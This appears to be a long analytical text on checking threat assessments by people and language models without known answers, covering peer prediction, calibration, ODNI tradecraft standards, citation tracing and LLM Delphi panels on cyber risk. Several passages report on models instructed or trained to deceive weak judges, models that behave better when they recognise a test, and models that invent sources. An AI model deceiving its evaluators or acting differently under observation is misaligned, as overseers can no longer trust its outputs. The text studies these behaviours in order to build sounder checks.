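These results depend on strong assumptions. Everyone must start from the same beliefs and draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, but Lehmann notes that real respondents often start from very different beliefs. The question must have a fixed list of answers. The panel must also be large, because the shares are unstable in a small one. Three analysts and two chatbots would be too few, though later versions of the method work with as few as three participants.

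Honesty is also the best strategy only if the others are honest. If everyone ignores the evidence, answers by coin toss and predicts an even split, either answer gets an information score of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and every prediction is exactly right. In a large panel, no assessor can then raise their score by changing strategy alone. With *a* set to 1, the scores of any panel average zero, so an honest panel scores no higher on average than the coin-tossers.

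MIT's *bayesian truth serum* describes projects that apply the method to medical diagnosis, chess and political forecasting. The evidence that the formula itself makes people more honest is thin. Lehmann notes that most experiments told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring. In one experiment, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donations were real, but said they would give 77% when the question was hypothetical. Those who were told that honesty would pay said 47%. This shows that the assurance can make answers more honest, but it would presumably have worked with any formula, or with no formula at all.

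### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler scheme for forecasts. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and rewards each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to look for the truth, they should look for it too.

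Assessors rewarded for agreeing can still settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all write zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each of these outcomes is stable, because no forecaster would gain by changing their answer alone. If they know that one of them always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

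Private information is also a problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article has reason to ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. This calculation does not apply to a classified report that only one agency holds.

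Their first experiment used questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win them only by random draw.

The typical standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. The accuracy and matching groups did not differ significantly, and both did better than the control group. When the researchers scored participants' full ranges rather than just their middle estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

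Lehmann objects that this study didn't test two teams predicting each other's answers. The superforecasters were competing on accuracy, so participants could reasonably treat them as the best available guide to the truth. The result supports rewarding people for predicting a panel that has its own incentive to be accurate, but it is much weaker evidence for rewarding two panels only for predicting each other.

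The second experiment did use two such teams, each of about a dozen skilled forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year under current policy and under 13 alternatives, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable results. They also found that later studies broadly supported parts of the ranking, such as the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams expected the stay-at-home order to prevent more deaths than any other single measure, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

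Only the forecast under current policy could be checked against the actual outcome. The teams' combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the country reported just under 379,000. One such miss is compatible with good calibration, because the true figure was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile. But it exposes a weakness in the reward. If the other team's median was near 280,000, a forecaster who had predicted 379,000 would have lost money for being right. The teams worked from published epidemiological models and news stories, so they could easily have made the same mistake for the same reason, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for sharing it.

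Of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the method for long-range catastrophes, as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. Using it only as a supplement is sensible, because accuracy scores identify the skilled forecasters in the first place.

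### Weak models scoring stronger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The method then gives out three roles. The source is the participant under evaluation, the target is another participant, and the expert is a separate model, often much weaker than both. The expert estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without having seen the source's answer and then after reading it. The source's score is

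*score* = ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 10% to 25%, the source scores ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the source scores −0.69. The method repeats this with every participant in both roles, then averages the scores each participant received as the source. A model that understands a difficult problem can often help the expert predict others' mistakes, so an informative answer should score higher than an empty one.

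Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. A second proof relaxes this assumption and shows that honesty is still approximately the best strategy with enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. The models' answers included their reasoning and were typically 300 to 1,000 words long. The researchers used the correct answers only to evaluate the results.

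In the training experiment, the researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a model with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly worked less well.

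Another experiment compared honest models with copies instructed to deceive. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the source because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading source does more damage to the expert's predictions and loses more points.

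When six experts were paired with six participant models, the share of questions on which the honest copy outscored the deceptive one ranged from 44% to 81%. The highest figure came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and a participant with 1.5 billion, even though the size gap is supposed to help when the participant is the larger model.

Detecting deception also differs from detecting mistakes. For each size of scoring model, the table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct. Qiu and colleagues included the consistency method as a comparison.

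| Scoring model's parameters | Peer prediction | Direct grading | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that such correlations are always low when one variable can only be right or wrong, and that averaging over whole fields gave a correlation of 0.50. This explains the small correlations but not the negative ones found with the largest expert, where higher peer prediction scores were associated with wrong answers. An agency would need some questions with known answers just to choose its expert, which Qiu and colleagues also recommend.

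The results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Threat assessments often depend on facts about particular groups and places, so the mathematics results are probably a poor guide to how well the method would work on such assessments.

The method can also reward deception when enough participants deceive. When a 7-billion-parameter expert scored a panel of four models, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. A much smaller expert still gave the honest models higher scores with two deceptive models on the panel, but its results were mixed with three. Honest models that share a false belief would presumably benefit in the same way, because each one's answer helps to predict the others'.

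### Correcting one model with another

If an agency knows that one assessor is calibrated, it can use that assessor to correct a cleverer one. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is guaranteed to help.

Suppose a strong model gives half the ports in a region a 10% chance of a theft this year and the other half a 70% chance. A cruder assessor gives every port 50%, and the agency knows this figure is calibrated. The strong model's average is 40%, so the two can't both be calibrated, and a bettor could exploit the conflict by arbitrage. The smallest correction that removes the conflict raises the strong model's forecasts to 20% and 80%.

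If thieves do strike half the ports, this correction improves the Brier score by 0.01, whichever ports they choose. It also keeps the strong model's ability to tell dangerous ports from safe ones. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when the two sets of forecasts can't both be calibrated. But if the cruder assessor is wrong and thieves strike only 40% of the ports, the same correction worsens the score by 0.01.

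They tested the method on multiple-choice questions with three families of small models. The version of each model trained to follow instructions was usually more accurate but overconfident, so they corrected it using the better-calibrated version from before that training. On one set of questions, the calibration error fell from 0.127 to 0.035 for Qwen3, from 0.253 to 0.134 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.166 to 0.022 for Ministral 3, with almost no change in accuracy. Using a dummy reference that gave every option the same probability instead helped much less.

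The method fits the corrections without correct answers, but it still needs separate evidence that the reference is calibrated. Kong and colleagues recommend getting this evidence from prior knowledge or a small set of questions with known answers. Police records might supply a base rate for thefts, but nobody has a comparable reference for a state's first use of nerve agent.

### Assessors that adapt to the checks

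A check also becomes less informative when someone optimises an assessor to pass it. Suppose a developer rewards a model only for consistent forecasts of attacks on ports. The model could learn to assume a 1% chance of an attack at every port every month and calculate all its answers from that, ignoring evidence such as police reports. The correlations between consistency and accuracy come from comparisons of models that, as far as anyone has reported, were not trained this way, so they would be of little use in judging the accuracy of a model that was.

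Optimising for agreement is at least as easy. Models trained on one another's approval can converge on a shared answer, and they may not need to communicate if they start with similar beliefs. An agency can cause the same problem without training a model. If it tries fifty prompts and keeps the one whose answers best match its existing assessments, the match no longer provides independent support for those assessments.

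Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained on people's ratings by the usual method, and that had learned from this training to mislead the raters. Peer prediction showed broadly the same pattern with this model as with the models instructed to deceive.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Work by developers and outside testers in 2025 and 2026 has shown that leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. They sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and in some experiments they behaved better when they identified the situation as a test. A long series of paired questions about boats and lorries is easy to recognise as a test, so a model could answer it carefully and consistently but still give a careless answer to an analyst in a hurry.

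An auditor can check whether a model behaves differently when tested by sending the same request with and without signs that it is a test. A clear difference would show that test results don't carry over to ordinary use. Finding no difference would prove less, because the model might have detected that both versions were tests. A safer method is to take real requests, change one fact in the documents, and send them through the channel that analysts normally use.

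Some checks are harder to pass without being right. A model that ignores the evidence fails when an auditor reverses a decisive finding, and a model that reacts to anything striking fails when the auditor adds a striking but irrelevant document. Questions about future events are harder still, because the model can't memorise the answers and no fixed pattern of answers scores well on all of them.

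An agency can extend that advantage to hidden facts by checking a few of them at random. Lehmann notes that even a small chance of verification keeps honesty the best strategy under a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model estimates the chance that each of 200 warehouses holds nerve agent, and inspectors then open ten at random. The expected penalty for each warehouse is a twentieth of the ordinary expected Brier score, so the model still does best by reporting its actual estimate. It can't be accurate only on the warehouses that will be checked, because they are chosen after it answers. But the inspectors must be able to enter any warehouse on the list, including those a hostile government wants to keep closed.

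## Reviewing sources and reasoning

Even when inspectors can't enter any of the warehouses, a reader can examine how the assessor reached its conclusion. Similarly, a bank studies a borrower's accounts because it has to decide on a loan before it knows whether the borrower will repay.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets nine "tradecraft standards" for their reports in *Analytic Standards* (2015), the same directive that sets the seven-step probability scale. Each agency must regularly evaluate its own reports against the standards, and ODNI runs a separate review programme across all the agencies.

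### The nine standards

| Standard | What a reader can find in the text | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the sources' quality and credibility | A description of the main sources, including possible bias | Whether the description is right |
| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | A likelihood, a level of confidence and the reasons for doubt | Whether the likelihood is right |
| 3. Separate evidence from assumptions and judgements | Wording that keeps them apart | Assumptions that the assessor didn't notice |
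| 4. Analyse alternatives | Other explanations, with arguments for and against | Explanations that nobody thought of |
| 5. Be relevant to the customer | Implications for the reader's decisions | Whether they would follow |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | The steps from evidence to conclusion | Evidence that the assessor left out |
| 7. Explain changes from earlier judgements | A statement of what changed and why | Whether it matches the earlier reports |
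| 8. Make accurate judgements | A claim clear enough to score later | Whether the claim is true |
| 9. Use visual information where appropriate | Maps and charts | Whether their data are right |

A reader can check much of what most standards require from the text alone, but not accuracy. ODNI partly avoids this problem by asking for the most accurate judgements that the available information allows, and by telling analysts not to avoid hard questions just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Its guidance for reviewers avoids it further. Tim van Gelder, who has studied the unpublished 26-page rating scale, explains that reviewers rate the other eight standards "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent", but rate accuracy "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". An unqualified prediction that the group will attack the port on 3 May would presumably get the top mark even if it was wrong.

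### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

A rating is reliable if different reviewers give the same report similar scores. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For threat assessments, the most useful kind would be predictive validity, meaning that highly rated reports turn out to be right more often.

The SWARM Project, a research group at the University of Melbourne to which van Gelder belonged, tested the reliability of the ODNI scale. It recruited 15 people with research training in the humanities and experience of marking essays, who practised on sample reports and agreed on how to apply the criteria. Over four days, each then rated the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems without discussing the scores. The researchers dropped the seventh standard because the invented problems had no earlier reports.

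They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports. The correlation is 1 if raters agree perfectly. By the convention they used, values below 0.40 are poor, those from 0.60 to 0.74 are good, and those above 0.75 are excellent.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
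| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

A single reviewer's score is therefore poor evidence of how another reviewer would rate the same report. Averaging helps because one rater's harshness offsets another's leniency. If a single rater's reliability is *r*, the standard formula for the average of *k* raters is

*reliability* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.366, this gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the measured values. Removing the standard about maps and charts raised the figure for three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would.

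The researchers recommend at least three raters. ODNI's own procedure also uses three people, as van Gelder notes, but two agree on a rating and the third checks it. The finding about averaged ratings may therefore not apply to it. The test reports were also simpler than real ones, because each problem came with all the information needed to solve it. Experienced intelligence reviewers might agree more than these raters did, or the harder material might make them agree less.

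### From agreement to accuracy

Fifteen raters who only counted headings would agree perfectly, but their scores would not measure how good the reports were. Some of the Melbourne raters raised a similar concern in a discussion afterwards. They complained of "box-ticking", in which a report earned marks for including an element, however poor it was. One said that the scale rewarded headings. Another had seen a report score very well without addressing the question. A third pointed out that an analyst could lose marks for explaining a probability badly but not for leaving the explanation out.

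There is little published evidence on whether the ODNI scale is valid. Van Gelder describes a second study by the same group, in which Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman compared ratings on the scale with those of the group's own experts, who used a different method, and found that the two broadly agreed. This is some evidence that the scale measures what experts regard as good reasoning, but the experts belonged to the research team, and nobody scored the reports against events. Van Gelder, who knew of no other published research, concludes that outsiders don't know how valid the scale is in practice. The claim that highly rated reports are right more often therefore remains untested in public.

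Poor reliability would also make the effect harder to find. If the true quality of a report's reasoning had a correlation of 0.5 with its accuracy, the correlation using one rater's scores would be only 0.5 × √0.366, or about 0.30. With three raters, it would be about 0.39.

An agency could run the test on old reports whose forecasts it has already scored. If 80% of the judgements in highly rated reports came true, compared with 70% in the others, the agency would need about 290 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 1,514 forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored would have been enough if someone had also rated the reasoning in the reports.

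Adding the ratings together can also hide a serious fault. Eight standards have numerical ratings, with a maximum of three points each, so a report with terrible logic and full marks for everything else would get 21 out of 24. Van Gelder prefers Mark Burgman's suggestion of setting minimum requirements, such as excellent logic for any report rated excellent overall. He also suggests that an experienced reviewer could start from full marks and look for faults. This is faster, and it relies on what a reviewer can establish more firmly, because a conclusion that contradicts the evidence is a definite fault, while a reviewer who finds no fault may have missed one.

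### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The fourth standard requires alternatives, and analysts have formal methods for producing them. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised the method to stop analysts from collecting support for the first explanation that came to mind.

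The table can expose evidence that seems useful but doesn't help to choose between explanations. For example, if the group at the port has been timing the harbour patrol, that fits smuggling as well as it fits an attack.

Counting the inconsistencies can mislead, however. Suppose a thorough police search of the group's premises finds no explosives, which would have only a 2% chance of happening if an attack were close. Two other findings count against smuggling. The group has no known buyers, which is true of 30% of smugglers, and its boats are slow, which is true of 40%. If these two findings are independent among smugglers, 12% of smugglers would show both. If each of the three findings is also nearly certain under the rival explanation, the evidence favours smuggling by about six to one. But an analyst who counts inconsistencies will choose the attack, because it has one and smuggling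 has two. The count also ignores how common smugglers and attackers were to begin with.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method in 2018 on intelligence analysts. Some had just learned it and used it to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses. Others from the same cohort had no such training and worked as they liked. The trained analysts judged the usefulness of each piece of information better, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent than the untrained group's. Making the probabilities consistent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%. The results mean that a completed table of hypotheses, whether a person or a model filled it in, is little reason to trust the probabilities given with it, though one experiment with one kind of problem can't show that the method never helps.

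### One paragraph, claim by claim

Suppose a language model writes this about the port, with a citation for each factual claim:

*The group bought four small boats in March. Police have confirmed that it is planning an attack on the port, and a local newspaper has independently reported the plan. A study by the port's insurer found that most groups that buy boats attack within a year. An attack this year is therefore likely.*

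A reviewer checks whether each cited source exists, supports the claim, and is the original source of the information.

| Claim | Does the source exist? | Does it say this? | Is it the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four boats | Yes, the seller's record | Yes | Yes |
| Police confirmation | Yes, a police summary | No, it says that an informant saw members timing the patrol | No, the informant is |
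| Newspaper report | Yes | Partly, it says that police fear an attack | No, it relies on the police summary |
| Insurer's study | No | | |

An invented source is the easiest fault to find, since a search may be enough. The police summary takes longer to check because the reviewer has to open a real document and notice that "confirmed" and "planning" are the model's words. For the newspaper article, the reviewer also has to trace where the newspaper got its information. That step can matter a great deal, as it did with Iraq's mobile laboratories, where nearly 100 reports came from one engineer.

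The last step is to check whether the conclusion follows from the remaining evidence, which is four boats and one informant's observation. That evidence also fits smuggling. The judgment that an attack is "likely", which means 55% to 80% on ODNI's scale, rested partly on a study that doesn't exist and a confirmation the police never gave. The group may still be planning an attack, but the paragraph gives no good reason to call one likely.

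Some official rules make such tracing easier. Citations under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* include a page number, where there is one, and a description of the source. According to McMahon's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), an AI tool would have to cite original documents, quote their exact words and keep facts apart from interpretation for its users to meet the third and fourth standards. If a surveillance team reports that a suspect ran stop lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report those facts rather than just write that the suspect drove "evasively". It may then add that such driving can be a way of shaking off surveillance, with a source for that too.

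Tracing tests only the written argument. The experiments on removing documents showed that a model's rationale can leave out an article that changed its forecast, and checking the citations would not reveal the omission.

### How often the citations fail

Two studies from 2025 suggest that these faults were common in models' answers. Kevin Wu and colleagues asked models medical questions and compared the answers with the sources they cited. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries review about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

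Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and both looked at short answers based on public sources. Error rates could be higher or lower for a long assessment based on secret documents. But a long report needs a very low error rate for all its citations to be right. If each citation has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a report with 20 citations has only a 36% chance of having no errors.

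### When every draft looks careful

Readers who can't trace the citations often judge a report by its appearance. This has some basis when people write the reports, because careless writers tend to skip the work of describing sources and setting out alternatives. Suppose that half of all drafts are careful, and that 80% of the careful drafts have these features but only 20% of the careless ones do. A reader who sees them can be 80% sure that the draft is careful. If a language model adds the same features to every draft, the probability falls back to 50%, because the features no longer distinguish careful drafts from careless ones.

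*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, with confident language and structured arguments that resemble human reasoning. The article argues this without measuring the effect. The false report on the Chinese ship fits this warning, since the analyst used AI to format a chatbot's answer as official intelligence.

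Recording how an assessment was made might restore some of the lost information. The Cipher Brief essay on new kinds of intelligence programme says that finished reports usually leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed, and argues that AI tools make it practical to keep a record of both. A log of the searches and documents behind a report would help a reviewer. A model's account of why it rejected an alternative would help less, because the model can write an equally tidy account for an alternative it never considered.

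### Language models as reviewers

An agency could also use a language model to review citations. Wu and colleagues used one to decide whether each source supported each statement, and its verdicts matched the consensus of medical experts 88% of the time. A model that accurate would be useful, but a person would still need to check the citations it flagged. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations are bad, and that the model misjudges 12% of the bad ones and 12% of the good ones. It will flag 44 bad citations and 114 good ones, so only 28% of the flagged citations will be bad. Only six of the 842 citations it approves will be bad, so a person could check 158 citations instead of 1,000.

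The approvals are less reassuring if the reviewing model shares the writer's errors, as models often do.

Deciding whether a source supports a sentence is also a much narrower task than judging a whole argument. Software can easily find a sentence that combines a confidence level with a probability word, which ODNI forbids, but finding an unstated assumption requires knowledge of the subject. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit asks, as an open research question, how to verify that a model's intelligence summaries are objective and traceable to their sources.

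Before relying on a reviewing model, an agency could test it by planting faults in sound reports. It could replace a source with one that says something weaker, or delete the evidence for a key step, and see whether the rating falls. It could also add headings and a list of alternatives without improving the argument. If the rating rises, the model too is rewarding the presence of these features rather than the quality of the reasoning. The agency can run this test without knowing the truth about the threat, because it knows which faults it planted, but passing the test would not show that highly rated reports are right more often.

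### Responsibility for AI-written analysis

McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst who wrote his paper at Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that the human analyst must remain responsible. He cites studies in which some office workers did better with AI tools, while others let the tool's judgement replace their own. He proposed adding a passage to ODNI's analytic standards requiring analysts to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The amended standards still don't mention AI.

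ODNI instead put the principle in a separate directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Intelligence personnel remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis derived from AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its recommendations. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or security prevents it. A month earlier, ODNI had issued a standard for citing AI-generated reports, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*.

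Most of the directive, including the labelling rule, doesn't cover a free public tool that an analyst uses lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else. If an analyst uses an ordinary free chatbot to draft an assessment from public sources, it could therefore reach readers without a label. Analysts also may not know when AI has helped to find or sort the material they read, as McMahon points out.

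The Cipher Brief opinion piece *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* argues that agencies built their sourcing and confidence standards for human workflows and so need to redesign them. Its open questions include how much confidence should accompany a machine-generated insight. McMahon's amendment would leave the standards largely as they are and clarify who has to meet them. The two positions are compatible, but McMahon's is much easier to write into a directive.

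Martin describes intelligence as delegation. On that view, an analyst who uses a language model delegates part of the work again. The policymaker can question the analyst, who can be expected to remember why she reached a conclusion and who may lose her job over a bad one. If the analyst questions the model, she gets newly generated text, and the model faces no comparable penalty. Holding the analyst responsible gives her a reason to check the model's work, but she also needs time and access to the sources. Suppose the model's draft has 30 citations, three of them false, and each takes ten minutes to trace, so checking them all takes five hours. If her manager wants a signature within the hour, she can check only six. If she picks those six at random, there is an even chance she will find none of the false ones.

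## A worked case: language models estimating the risk of cyberattacks

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models estimate risks such as the chance that a criminal group with AI help succeeds in creating malware. Nobody can observe the true success rate, because criminals don't report their failures, so Lorenz and Fritz applied several indirect checks to the same estimates.

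### Five personas and two rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a structured way of collecting estimates from experts. Each expert reads the same briefing and writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the numbers and arguments, and the experts revise their estimates. The experts repeat this process until the estimates settle or the planned rounds run out. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

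Lorenz and Fritz prompted one language model to answer as five people: a defensive security specialist, an engineer who takes malware apart, a researcher in AI security, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. A mediator, also a model, summarised the first answers without recommending a number, and each persona then revised or confirmed its estimate. The panel's estimate was the plain average of the five final answers. Repeating one human study this way with GPT-5.1 took 55 requests and five minutes, and cost $1.69.

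Two of the four tests were necessary conditions for a reliable assessor. Its estimates had to be accurate on proxy questions and respond to evidence, and failing either test would disqualify it. The other two tests, agreement with human experts and sound reasoning, could only corroborate the estimates. A model that disagrees with the experts might still be right, because experts make mistakes.

### Guessing a missing score

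The proxy questions came from three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI agents (language models that can run commands and use other tools). BountyBench gave the success rates of ten agents at detecting, exploiting and patching real software flaws. Cybench had scores for 20 agents on 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and CyberGym had scores for 23 agents on 1,507 known vulnerabilities. Lorenz and Fritz removed one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and short descriptions of the agents.

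The estimates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. They were also close to the true scores, missing on Cybench by an average of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus. Correlation alone doesn't show that estimates are close, because an assessor that overstated every score by 20 points could also have a high correlation.

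The number of requests implies that these tests used only one round, with no feedback from the mediator. The results therefore apply to the average of five first answers and don't show whether the second round helps.

The ranges that the models gave around their estimates were much worse, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz required ranges to contain the truth about as often as their stated confidence level implies. The models' ranges fail this necessary condition, even though the central estimates do well. Someone planning defences might use the central estimates and ignore the ranges, but would then have no estimate from the model of how bad things could get.

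Memorised answers probably don't explain the accuracy. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared after the developers' stated training cutoffs for both models. Cybench is older, so Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall its scores without any other information. The average errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus, roughly three to four times as large as before.

### Hiding the names

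To test whether the panels responded to evidence, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise after removing the agents' names and descriptions, the benchmark's name, or both. When both were removed, the correlation on Cybench fell to about zero, so the panels had been using the information they were given.

The effect was smaller on BountyBench. In the first version of the paper, the correlation there was still about 0.82 with everything hidden, because the scores themselves follow patterns. For example, most agents patch flaws more often than they detect them, and guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79.

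Some of the descriptions also hint at the answer. On Cybench, the description of Claude 4 Opus includes the phrase "higher success rate", and the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro includes "lower success". A panel could have improved its estimates by using these hints, and removing the descriptions would then have made it less accurate simply because the hints were gone. The hints can't explain everything, since four of the 20 agents had no description. Giving the panel the names without the descriptions would show how much the hints matter.

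Lorenz and Fritz also tested how the GPT-5.1 panel responds to evidence on a question whose answer is decades or centuries away. They repeated a study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, and gave the panel observations from after 2018 that the experts had not had. The panel's median estimates fell by about 20%. Lorenz and Fritz claim only that the panel can take new observations into account, not that its estimates fell by the right amount.

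### Two human panels that disagreed

For a comparison with experts, Lorenz and Fritz used a workshop that Murray, Papadatos and colleagues ran with cybersecurity specialists and described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). The specialists estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. They knew only which Cybench task was the hardest the model could solve, and that professional forecasters had put the chance of success without a model at 25%.

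The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each of five tasks. The table shows the average of each group's final estimates alongside estimates from a crude rule that starts at 30% and adds ten percentage points per task.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Panel A | Panel B | Crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 40% |
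| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 50% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 60% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 70% |

Panel A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Panel B replied, in effect, that developing real malware involves many connected problems, unlike the isolated puzzles in contests, and that few people know how to use a model well for that work. Murray and colleagues see finding this key disagreement as one benefit of the exercise.

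The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from Panel A by 5.0 points, and the Opus panel differed from it by 12.8. Lorenz and Fritz emphasise that GPT-5.1 was closer to one human panel than the human panels were to each other.

That test is easy to pass when the humans disagree so much, because any set of estimates between the two panels' is within 8.3 points of at least one of them. The crude rule uses no knowledge of malware, yet it is 3.5 points from Panel A, closer than GPT-5.1. Choosing that rule took hindsight, but a similar habit may have affected the experts. Some of them told Murray and colleagues that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had inclined them to raise their estimate each time, and Lorenz and Fritz showed the models the tasks in the same order.

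The human panels were also tiny. Panel A had four experts for the first two tasks and three for the rest, while Panel B had three and then two. One persuasive person in either group could have produced much of the 16.6-point gap.

The model in the last row was hypothetical when the experts met. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 93% of Cybench, but we can't tell from that score whether 72% or 38% was the better estimate of the criminals' chance of success.

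### A ransom with two meanings

A second human study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered a whole attack. It presents nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack. In each model, the expected annual damage depends on the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Of 43 experts approached, nine estimated how AI would change these factors for ransomware attacks on small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

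The researchers put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, also with five personas. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If a model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the experts' figures, its estimate of the total damage is an eighth of theirs. In some cases in the study, the model's and the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

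Murray and colleagues suggest that the model resembles the more conservative experts. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study with GPT-5.1 and Opus, they found a simpler explanation for one of the quantities. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question about the average ransom was unclear about whether to include victims who pay nothing. Including them gives 0.3 × $550,000, or $165,000.

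The human experts answered with the amount that paying victims give. On each model's panel, four of the five personas started from $165,000 instead. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. The $165,000 figure is 70% below $550,000, which matches the largest shortfall Murray and colleagues reported. The match may be a coincidence, since they used a different model and don't say which quantity had that shortfall.

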